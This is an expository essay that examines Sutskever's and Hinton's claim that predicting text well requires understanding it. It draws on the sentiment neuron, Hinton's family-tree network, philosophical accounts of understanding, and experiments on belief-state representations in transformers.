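# Does learning to predict the next word produce understanding? The claims of Hinton and Sutskever and the evidence

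## What does a language model learn to do, and what might "understanding" mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of writing through it and adjusting it to improve its predictions. These models can answer questions, write programs and hold conversations, but people disagree about whether they understand what they are doing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, hold that predicting text well enough requires understanding it. Critics reply that a system can predict well without understanding, or that the word does not apply to such systems at all. The dispute is partly about facts, such as what good prediction requires and what a network learns in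 training, and partly about what "understanding" means, which people can disagree about even when they accept the same experimental results.

### Predicting the next token

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of "funky", which can split into "fun" and "ky". Most English words stay whole or nearly whole because English dominates the training text. Words in other languages split into more pieces. For example, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens.

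Given the words "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's illustration assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The software produces even an answer of several pages this way, one token at a time.

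Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The usual measure is the loss, also called cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over all the predictions. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it),

where Σ means adding up over every position t. Suppose the model put a probability of 0.25 on the right token. That prediction costs ln 4 = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or, with logarithms to base two, 2 bits. A probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of 0.5 costs one bit. A probability of 0.01 costs 6.6 bits, so a model pays heavily for nearly ruling out what then happens.

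On ordinary text the loss cannot fall to zero, because writers continue the same beginning in different ways. If a context is followed by "all" 60% of the time and "the" 40% of the time, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67 nats, while a model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.98. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the actual frequencies, and the loss that remains is the text's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty. Training therefore pushes the model to match what people write, whether or not it is true.

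Before today's language models existed, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter and corrected their mistakes. In the sample that Jurafsky and Martin reprint in their textbook, the player guesses all of "THE" correctly but has to be told the first three letters of "ROOM" before guessing the M. Most of the errors fall at the beginnings of words, where many continuations are possible. The textbook describes training a language model as the same game played over billions of tokens, except that the network changes after each wrong guess.

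### What training changes inside the network

Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Training starts with weights that produce almost useless predictions. The software runs a batch of text through the network, computes the loss and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss. It then adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this process, called gradient descent, a very large number of times.

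The training text itself provides the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) prints the relevant lines of code from nanoGPT, a small public implementation, in which the correct answers are the input shifted by one token. A passage of a thousand tokens therefore yields about a thousand scored predictions in one pass. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts of geography. If the trained network contains something that works like such a rule, gradient descent produced it because having it lowered the loss.

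Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin call the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens' vectors into later ones. In the phrase "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home", for example, attention can link "her" to "she". A small sub-network then processes each vector separately. Both operations add their results to the vector rather than replacing it, so each token has a running record that every layer can use and add to. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2025), an American engineering college, give vector lengths of 4,096, 12,288 or more numbers. The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the last vector in the top layer.

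Most of the evidence about understanding in language models concerns these vectors. Their values while the network processes a particular text are called its activations. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information, such as whether a noun is plural. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. This means that a fixed weighted sum of the vector's numbers is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation, such as finding the person to whom a pronoun refers. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* recounts how Chris Olah's team at OpenAI built a research programme on features and circuits in 2020 and offered both ideas as speculative claims about how networks work.

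Training changes a model's weights, but a user's prompt changes only its activations, so whatever the model picks up from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

### Pretraining and post-training

Training a model to predict the next word in a large corpus is called pretraining, and the resulting base model makes a poor assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early GPT model responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation of the text because lists of such requests exist.

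Developers therefore train the base model further, in a process called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with good responses. It still predicts tokens, but only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate answers, and training shifts probability towards the preferred one. In the last stage, the model answers problems that software can check, such as mathematics problems, and each correct answer earns a reward that is used to adjust the weights.

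Sutskever and Hinton's argument is about prediction, but the models people use in 2026 have had post-training as well as pretraining, which complicates the evidence. In one stage of post-training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded when it gets them right, with no human text to match. A chat model's success on a hard mathematical problem may therefore depend a good deal on that stage. Small networks trained only on prediction, and base models before any tuning, are a cleaner test of what prediction does by itself, though they are weaker systems.

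### Two ways to predict a falling object

Jurafsky and Martin use sentences with the last word missing to show what a network might learn from prediction. "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" could teach it that these are flowers. "The square root of 4 is" could teach it some mathematics, and "The professor said that", if "he" follows often enough, could teach it to associate professors with men. But the network might not learn these things. It might fill in the square root by calculating, or because the phrase is common and its weights have in effect memorized it. If both methods give "2" the same probability, the loss is the same. Does a network that has only memorized the phrase understand square roots?

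*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, offers a framework for such questions. The four authors, who come from cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, don't defend a single definition of understanding. They treat it as a relation between a system and a target, and ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to specify both. The question "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither precisely. The system might be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it. The target might be the meanings of words or English syntax, and a model could understand one but not the other.

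The paper's central example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed times and distances and returns the distance listed for the given time. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which gives about 44 metres for a fall of three seconds. The formula ignores the air resistance that real objects meet, so EQUATION does slightly worse on a hypothetical test, getting 76% of the questions right compared with 83% for LOOK-UP.

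Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark considers the test score at least part of what understanding is, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode considers the score indirect evidence of understanding, and prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures part of the process that produced the data. Another test score would not settle their disagreement, which is about how scores relate to understanding.

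Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. EQUATION ranks above LOOK-UP on this account because it contains an explicit relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only separate pairs of numbers. The account also allows for depth. On one view that the review describes, Newton's laws of motion make a deeper model than Kepler's laws of the planets because Kepler's follow from Newton's. It is difficult, however, to say which internal properties count and to detect them reliably in a network that nobody designed by hand. A system might also have the right structure but fail to use it properly. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it; most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the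 law.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a definition intended to close this gap. A system understands a property of its target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles connect that model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. The last condition excludes internal structure that doesn't help the system predict. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, in part because what they learn unifies different phenomena only weakly.

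On an ability-based account, understanding consists in performance, whatever mechanism lies behind it. Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use, which suggests that a person who can use "bottle" properly in varied situations understands it. If only the imagined test matters, this account favours LOOK-UP, which scores 83 to EQUATION's 76. But most people who use tests to judge understanding also want to know how a system handles new cases. If asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer because its table holds only whole seconds, while EQUATION computes one as before. An ability-based account can therefore also place EQUATION first, provided that the ability in question extends beyond the stored cases.

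That proviso raises a problem, because any set of tests is finite and the ability is supposed to be general. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum? Scores can also mislead when developers tune a system to a well-known test, and they can miss an ability that would show under other conditions. Researchers who began by measuring performance therefore often end up looking inside the system to find out how far its successes are likely to extend.

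Some philosophers would add to either account that the internal model, or the ability, must have arisen through the right sort of causal connection with its target. Chen and colleagues use an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". To learn what class 949 is about, one can look at the training images and at what the people labelling them had in mind, which was strawberries. For the falling objects, this requirement doesn't rank the two programs until we know their histories. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to particular objects falling through air, and it may understand something about those falls, though hardly gravity in general. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's origins, but its formula is good evidence that somebody's measurements shaped it at some point. If so, it might count as understanding gravity in general. People who rank the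 two programs differently on these grounds may be assuming different histories.

The other possible requirement is experience. In an example that the review takes from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is, though the girl may know what the word means. Perhaps understanding some things, such as grief, requires having felt them. This requirement does not readily settle whether either program understands falling objects, since their descriptions include nothing about experience. The closest parallel that Chen and colleagues find is John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. A Chinese speaker's experience differs from his, and they think this may contribute to the intuition that only the speaker understands. No theory or measure of experience is widely accepted,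 so the requirement is hard to apply to any machine. It may also not be a separate requirement, because experience could just be the only way to acquire an adequate internal model of love, in which case the understanding would still lie in the model.

Freeborn combines these accounts, but they can also conflict when applied to the same system. For example, developers now train some models partly on text that other models wrote. This can improve performance, which is a gain in understanding on an ability-based account, but it also weakens the causal link between the model and the things the text is about.

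## What do Sutskever and Hinton claim?

Sutskever was Hinton's student at the University of Toronto, and in 2012 they and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success set off the present wave of work on neural networks. Both hold that a network can't predict text really well without understanding it. Sutskever's version grew out of a 2017 OpenAI experiment on product reviews and is mostly about what accurate prediction implies. Hinton's goes back to a small network from the mid-1980s that learned how the members of two families were related, and it is also a theory of how people understand language.

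### The sentiment neuron

By 2017, researchers had been training networks to predict text for years, but it was unclear whether predicting single characters would teach a network anything as general as whether a review was favourable. To build a program that recognised favourable reviews, researchers normally paid people to label reviews as positive or negative and trained the program on the labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) instead trained a network only to predict the next character, then checked whether it had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

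They trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text (in English, a byte is usually one character). The network, an older type than the transformer, read one byte at a time. It summarized the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units, which it updated after every byte. After a month of training on four graphics processors, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte, the same as that of a model that always gave the correct next byte a probability of 0.46.

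The team then ran sentences from film reviews through the network and trained a small classifier to judge, from a weighted sum of the units, whether each sentence was positive or negative. Researchers now call this kind of classifier a probe. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. OpenAI's post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reports that the classifier needed 232 labelled sentences to match the 30 models, which had trained on 6,920.

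Most of the 4,096 units contributed very little. One unit had a high value for positive text and a low value for negative text. On another set of film reviews, from IMDB, judging each review by this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, and using all the units raised that only to 92.88%. The unit's value changed as the network read. In a sentence complaining that 99.8 percent of something "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end.

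These scores alone don't show that the network had grasped much about the reviews, because an earlier classifier that relied on phrases of up to three words reached 91.87% on the same IMDB test. It is more striking that the unit formed without any labels and that the network used it. Radford and colleagues tested this use with an intervention, which means deliberately changing a network's internal activity to see whether the output changes as predicted. They held the unit at its positive or negative extreme while the network wrote new reviews. The network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" when the unit was held positive and "A waste of time and money." when it was held negative. This control over the output was imperfect, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item." The team thought the cause might be that the training text contained more than five times as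 many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

What the network had learned was closely tied to product reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews it scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a simple classifier based on short phrases. Radford and colleagues pointed out that people reviewing a restaurant or hotel write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which don't come up in product reviews. The network did worse still at judging similarity of meaning between image descriptions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". This suggests that if prediction makes a network represent things, it represents the things its training text is about. That is one reason the later argument concerns models trained on very diverse text.

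Radford and colleagues left open why sentiment ended up in one unit. They thought sentiment was probably very useful for predicting the rest of a review, as it would be if writers who start out angry tend to keep complaining. In OpenAI's post, the team said they were "very surprised" and believed the phenomenon was general among certain large networks that predict the next step in their input. They based this conjecture on one network trained on one kind of text.

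### What accurate prediction implies, according to Sutskever

Sutskever later called this work the precursor to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. By October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, he was making a much broader claim. He discussed GPT-3 with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), and argued that a system that guesses what comes next really well "must have a real degree of understanding". He asked listeners to imagine reading a mystery novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the culprit. A very good predictor might narrow the next word to the names of two or three characters, as an attentive reader can, and Sutskever thought this was impossible "without really going deep into the meaning of the novel".

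He called this an intuitive argument. It applies only to a system that predicts words like the culprit's name well, and he didn't report that GPT-3 could solve an unfamiliar mystery. He also did not expect that making GPT models much larger, with no other change, would let them beat the world chess champion, unless somebody had happened to put a great deal of very good chess data on the internet.

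Sutskever added that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", whereas it is easy to measure how well a network predicts. He agreed when Greenberg suggested that prediction therefore operationalizes understanding, meaning that it replaces a vague idea with something measurable. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI*, a talk published in April 2023, Sutskever says that prediction "is the way you operationalize understanding". Developers want a network that understands but cannot train for that directly, so they train it to predict.

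This could mean two things. If understanding is defined as predicting well, a better predictor understands more by definition, and the detective novel adds nothing to the argument. If prediction is only a stand-in for understanding, a program can predict better without understanding more. LOOK-UP, for example, scored higher than EQUATION on falling objects without containing any relation between time and distance. Sutskever seems to mean the second, since he argues that prediction and understanding should improve together in the case of text because of what a network has to learn.

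He gave this argument most fully in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after the release of GPT-4. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever grants that a network trained on prediction may look as if it only learns statistical correlations in text. But he says that to capture those correlations really well, the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He describes text as a projection of the world. A shadow is a similar kind of projection, since it loses most of a solid object's detail but still carries information about its shape. He thinks the network learns from this projection about people's hopes, motivations and situations, and that the more accurately it predicts, the finer the detail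 it captures. This argument rests on an idea about compressing data that Sutskever had held since OpenAI's early days.

He calls what the network learns a world model. Researchers who test for world models generally use the term more narrowly, to mean an internal representation from which someone can reconstruct the state of what the text describes, even though the text doesn't state it. For example, if the text lists only the moves of a game, someone could use the representation to work out where the pieces are.

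Sutskever told Huang the detective story too, to explain why GPT-4 was better than the model behind ChatGPT. He said that a network's understanding of the text keeps increasing as it gets better at predicting the culprit's name. On this view, understanding comes in degrees, and GPT-4 had more of it because it predicted the next word more accurately. He said post-training teaches the network how its developers want it to behave and doesn't teach it new knowledge, so on his account the understanding comes from pretraining.

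Huang asked what pictures would add. Sutskever replied that networks trained only on text already treat red as more similar to orange than to blue. He suggested that visual information gets into text slowly, so a network can make up for a lack of pictures by training on far more text than any person could read.

Sutskever put the claim most strongly in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict what people write could do better than people. Sutskever answered that a network can't predict the next token well unless it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That reality includes the thoughts, feelings and ideas that lead people to write as they do, so he argued that a good enough predictor could deduce those too. He concluded that one could ask such a network what a person of great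 insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, he said, the network might extrapolate from the ordinary people in its training text, though only up to a point.

This goes well beyond the detective novel. A fair mystery contains both the clues that identify the culprit and, on the last page, the answer, so training can reward a network for predicting it correctly. The corpus doesn't contain what a person wiser than anyone alive would have said, so training can't directly reward the network for predicting that. Sutskever's answer therefore depends on how well the network generalizes from what it has read.

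### Sutskever on generalization in 2025

By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and sounded less satisfied with how models generalize. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview with Patel, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it brings back the first. Yet models that do this also score very well on hard tests.

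Sutskever compared the models to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and memorizes every technique. A second student practises for only 100 hours and also does really well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, because that student has some ability that doesn't come from practising contest problems.

Sutskever had said much of this before. In 2022 he told Greenberg that a GPT model is familiar with nearly every topic, while people know far fewer topics but more deeply. At Stanford he said that a person can learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, while a network needs a very large number of mathematics books. In 2025 he still described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He also suggested that post-training partly caused the models' odd failures, because companies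 design training tasks with well-known tests in mind.

Sutskever's expectations of further scaling changed. In 2022 he expected future GPT models to gain depth. By 2025 he doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and he thought people might simply have a better way of learning. He argued that people learn mathematics and programming well, even though these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He also admitted that it is hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, since it may make a mistake just because the data happened to give little support on that point.

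None of this contradicts the claim that an extremely good predictor of text would have to understand it, but it does count against a generous reading of what Sutskever told Huang about existing models. A model with a good representation of the process behind the text should cope fairly well with cases the text doesn't cover, and Sutskever now says that models handle such cases much worse than people do.

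### Hinton's two families

Three decades before the sentiment neuron, Hinton (1986) looked for meaningful internal features in a trained network. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, he wanted to see whether a network could develop its own representations of the things it learned about. He drew up two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Twelve relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connected them in 104 facts. Each fact had three parts, as in "Victoria, husband, James", and the network had to produce the third from the first two. If there were two right answers, as with Colin's two aunts, it had to produce both.

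Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that Victoria was English or which generation she belonged to. The network had to turn the 24 people into patterns of activity over just six units, and the twelve relations into patterns over another six. Later layers combined the two patterns to produce an answer. Hinton didn't choose what these units would stand for. He trained the network by gradient descent on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, until it got all of them right.

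When he examined the six units for people, he found that one mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate level for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appears in the facts, but all three help to predict the answers. None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's explanation was that the relation already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female no matter whose aunt she is. One of the six units for relations served only to predict the sex of the answer.

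Features like these let the network work out an answer in small steps, which Hinton called micro-inferences. For example, if the first person is old and the relation is "husband", the answer should also be an old person in the conventional families he had drawn. Several such steps can single out one person. Most units did not encode nationality, so what the network learned from one family also helped it with the other.

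Hinton kept four facts out of the training set and trained the network twice, starting from different random weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Direct associations between people and answers can't explain this. In the training facts, the person in each test question never appears with the correct answer but does appear with other people, so those associations would favor a wrong answer. Looking up the answers in a table of the 100 training facts would also have failed.

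Hinton tested only eight answers in total, and he had designed the conditions carefully. The two families have the same structure, and representing each person with only six units encourages the network to find what people have in common. He claimed only to have found at least one way of learning such representations. The experiment shows that training a network to complete facts can produce useful features that nobody put in. It provides little evidence about how often this will happen in a much larger network, with more room to memorize and far less regular text.

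In 1986 Hinton was careful not to say that the network understood anything. He proposed describing a unit by listing the people for whom it was active, to avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means".

### "Glorified autocomplete" and how people understand

By 2023, Hinton was telling people who called chatbots glorified autocomplete that they hadn't thought through what really good autocomplete would involve. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes him as saying, "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." Hinton said there was no other way, and that by training something to predict the next word really well, "you're actually forcing it to understand".

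Gelman bases his objection on introspection. He writes that in research meetings he often does something like autocomplete. A colleague describes a problem, it reminds him of a related one, and he passes on what he knows about that. His answers can be useful even though he understands the colleague's problem only shallowly. At other times he has to stop and reason carefully, which feels quite different to him. He suspects that Hinton, who may always think carefully, credits chatbots with careful thinking when they are only doing the shallow kind. One of Gelman's readers replied that two kinds of thinking can feel different without being different.

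Another reader asked how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. Hinton gives no reason in the quotation, but Bob Carpenter, who works with Gelman, offered one in the same discussion. He argued that a system can't take part sensibly in a conversation, or even use pronouns properly, unless it keeps track of who did what to whom and in what order. People would normally call whatever keeps track of this a model of the world. Carpenter added that the general idea is older than chatbots, because researchers have claimed since at least the 1970s that solving language would require solving all of artificial intelligence.

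Hinton's later account of understanding starts from ideas in his 1986 paper, which opens with two theories of what a concept is. One defines a concept by its relationships to other concepts, and the other treats it as a set of features. The family-tree network combined the two theories by learning features of people to predict their relationships. In a footnote, Hinton suggested that words work in a similar way. The form of a word gives very little indication of its meaning, and because many words are ambiguous, like "bank", a system has to use the surrounding phrase or sentence to find each word's meaning.

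Hinton developed this into a fuller account in his later lectures. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he compared words to Lego bricks, which people can put together to make a rough model of almost anything. Unlike a real brick, a word has a shape in thousands of dimensions, and the shape can change somewhat to suit its neighbours. In this account, understanding a sentence means adjusting the shapes of its words until they fit together well. This is a reasonable informal description of how a transformer's layers adjust each token's vector to suit the tokens before it. Hinton thinks that people understand language in much the same way.

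A transformer's design is not evidence about the brain, though. Hinton himself wrote in 1986 that the step in training that works backwards through the network, from errors in the output to changes in the weights, was "quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain". People and networks could still represent words in similar ways despite learning them differently, but showing this would take separate evidence. The family-tree network provides none, because it involved no measurements of people.

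Sutskever's claim depends less on this comparison. If people understand language in some entirely different way, Hinton would be wrong about people, but Sutskever could still be right in his main argument, that an accurate predictor of text has to understand it. Sutskever does sometimes draw the comparison himself. He told his Stanford audience that artificial neurons are similar to biological ones "if you squint", and that a large network that guesses the next word well may not be so different from a person speaking. But in the same talk he stressed that people and networks learn in quite different ways.

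### The argument in four premises

Sutskever and Hinton share the argument from prediction, which needs four premises, though neither man sets it out step by step. If all four are true, training a network to predict diverse text well produces understanding.

1. **Predicting diverse text well requires a model of what produced it.** The detective novel is meant to support this premise, which applies to any good predictor, however it came about. It would be false if a system could predict just as well from shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual text without keeping track of what the text describes.

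2. **Training finds such a model.** Even if a perfect predictor needed one, gradient descent might produce a network that predicts fairly well by other means. The sentiment neuron and the family-tree network show that training can produce meaningful features without anyone specifying them, but one sentiment feature and a few facts about 24 people are a long way from a model of the world.

3. **The network uses the model to produce its output.** A probe might find information inside a network that plays no part in its predictions. Radford and colleagues addressed this for sentiment by changing the unit and watching the reviews change with it.

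4. **Having such a model and using it is understanding.** People who judge understanding by a system's internal model can accept this premise, while those who think it also requires experience, or the right causal connection with the world, can accept the other three and still reject the conclusion. Hinton's view that people understand language in much the same way is a reason to accept it, if he is right about people.

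## Does accurate prediction require a model of what produced the text?

Mathematics supports part of the first premise, that predicting diverse text well requires a model of what produced it. A predictor reaches the lowest possible loss only if its probabilities equal the source's, and for some sources that requires keeping track of something not stated in the text. But this result applies only to perfect prediction, and a model can come close to that loss without doing this.

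### What the lowest possible loss requires

Suppose that in some context the source produces token x next with probability p(x), and the model gives that token the probability q(x). The model's expected loss is −Σ p(x) ln q(x), where Σ now runs over all possible tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it into two parts:

expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The first part is the source's entropy, which no model can reduce. The second is the divergence between source and model, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. It can't be negative. For every positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. So Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] is at most Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x) − 1], which is at most zero because probabilities add up to one. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q(x) = p(x)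 for every token. In the earlier example, the model that assigned 0.9 and 0.1 had a loss of 0.98 nats, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.31 is divergence.

The expected loss over a whole corpus is the average of these losses, weighted by how often each context occurs. A model reaches the minimum only if it matches the source in every context the source produces. It then also matches the probability of every complete text, since that is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training on one token at a time therefore doesn't limit an ideal model to predicting only one token ahead.

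### A source with a hidden state

How much a model has to keep track of depends on the source. For a series of fair coin flips, the right probability is always one half and the past is irrelevant. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, a study of how much longer histories improve prediction, analyses a more useful example called the even process. The even process flips a fair coin and writes a single 0 on heads and a pair of 1s on tails, so runs of 1s always have even length, as in 0110011110. The latent state is whether the source is in the middle of a pair, and nothing in the text marks it.

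A flip produces 1.5 symbols on average, so two-thirds of all symbols come straight after a flip and the other third are the second 1 of a pair. One symbol in three is a 0, so a predictor that ignores history can do no better than giving 0 a probability of 1/3 and 1 a probability of 2/3. Its average loss is (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ 1.5 = 0.918 bits per symbol. A predictor that tracks whether the current run of 1s is odd or even has a loss of one bit when a flip is due and zero when the second 1 of a pair is due. Its average loss is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol, which is the entropy of the source.

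What about a predictor that looks only at the previous symbol? After a 0, a flip is due and the cost is one bit. After a 1, the predictor can't tell whether that was the first or second of a pair. Both are equally likely, so it should give another 1 a probability of 3/4, at an average cost of 0.811 bits. Overall it pays 0.874 bits. Longer windows do better, but whenever a run of 1s fills the window, the predictor again can't tell whether the run so far is odd or even. Runs can be of any length, so no fixed window always suffices, as *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) also points out. The costs are easy to work out:

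| Past symbols the predictor can see | Average loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9183 |
| 1 | 0.8742 |
| 2 | 0.7925 |
| 4 | 0.7296 |
| 10 | 0.6745 |
| 20 | 0.6669 |
| All since the last 0 | 0.6667 |

This example supports the first premise in one respect: any predictor that reaches the minimum has to treat odd and even runs differently, however it does so, and whether a run is odd or even is the latent state. But a predictor that sees only the last 20 symbols comes within 0.0003 bits of the minimum. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) derives the general pattern for this process, in which the gap shrinks exponentially as the window grows but never reaches zero. A table with an entry for each of the 28,656 possible windows of 20 symbols would predict almost as well as a rule that stores one bit. The table would resemble LOOK-UP, the program that stored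 observed falls, and the rule would resemble EQUATION.

### Belief states inside transformers

A predictor often can't be sure of the latent state. If a reader starts at a random point in the even process, the chance that the source is between pairs is 2/3. After one 1 the chance drops to 1/2, after a second it returns to 2/3, and it keeps alternating until the first 0 shows that the source is between pairs. These probabilities over latent states are the reader's belief state. More generally, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as anything computed from the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does.

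We would like to know whether such states exist inside a chat model, but nobody can write down the latent states of English. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers on artificial sources whose belief states they could calculate. They call Sutskever's claim about the reality behind each token a natural intuition, but not a formal one. They also distinguish between two things a predictor must do, which are to learn the rules of the source and to use the text so far to work out which state the source is in.

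One source, Mess3, has three latent states and produces three tokens. A belief about which state it is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the ideal belief, and the points it can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-number activation vectors to the ideal beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. The fit also held for activations they had left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong text, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

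For Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state exactly. A network that represented only these probabilities would show the same fractal, so the fractal is weaker evidence than it appears. A second source gives better evidence. It repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first and second bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but predicting later bits requires knowing which of the two comes next. This source has 36 distinct belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

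Training on the next token can preserve such distinctions because a difference that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a network that has discarded it will then predict badly. For a recurrent network, which carries forward only a summary of the past, this amounts to a proof that an optimal summary contains everything in the past that helps predict the future. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, because a transformer can look back at the earlier tokens. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So even where accurate prediction requires the distinctions, it doesn't require the linear representation that training produced.

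The sources in these experiments had only three to five latent states, and the team didn't intervene on the activations to test whether the transformers used them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues addressed both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). They gave six openly available language models, from Meta, Google and the Qwen team, sequences of 20,000 letters produced by 40 artificial sources. Thirty of the sources were new, so their sequences are unlikely to have appeared in the training data. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes could then recover the ideal belief states from the activations, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the source.

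Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief the model represented at the last ten letters with a different one. The model's output moved towards the probabilities that fit the new belief, and injecting a random belief had no such effect. But a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and they could not rule out that this part alone moved the output. They had also selected sources on which the models predicted well. Even on these sources, the model they examined most closely, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as accurately as an ideal predictor that sees only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained better information than its output reflected.

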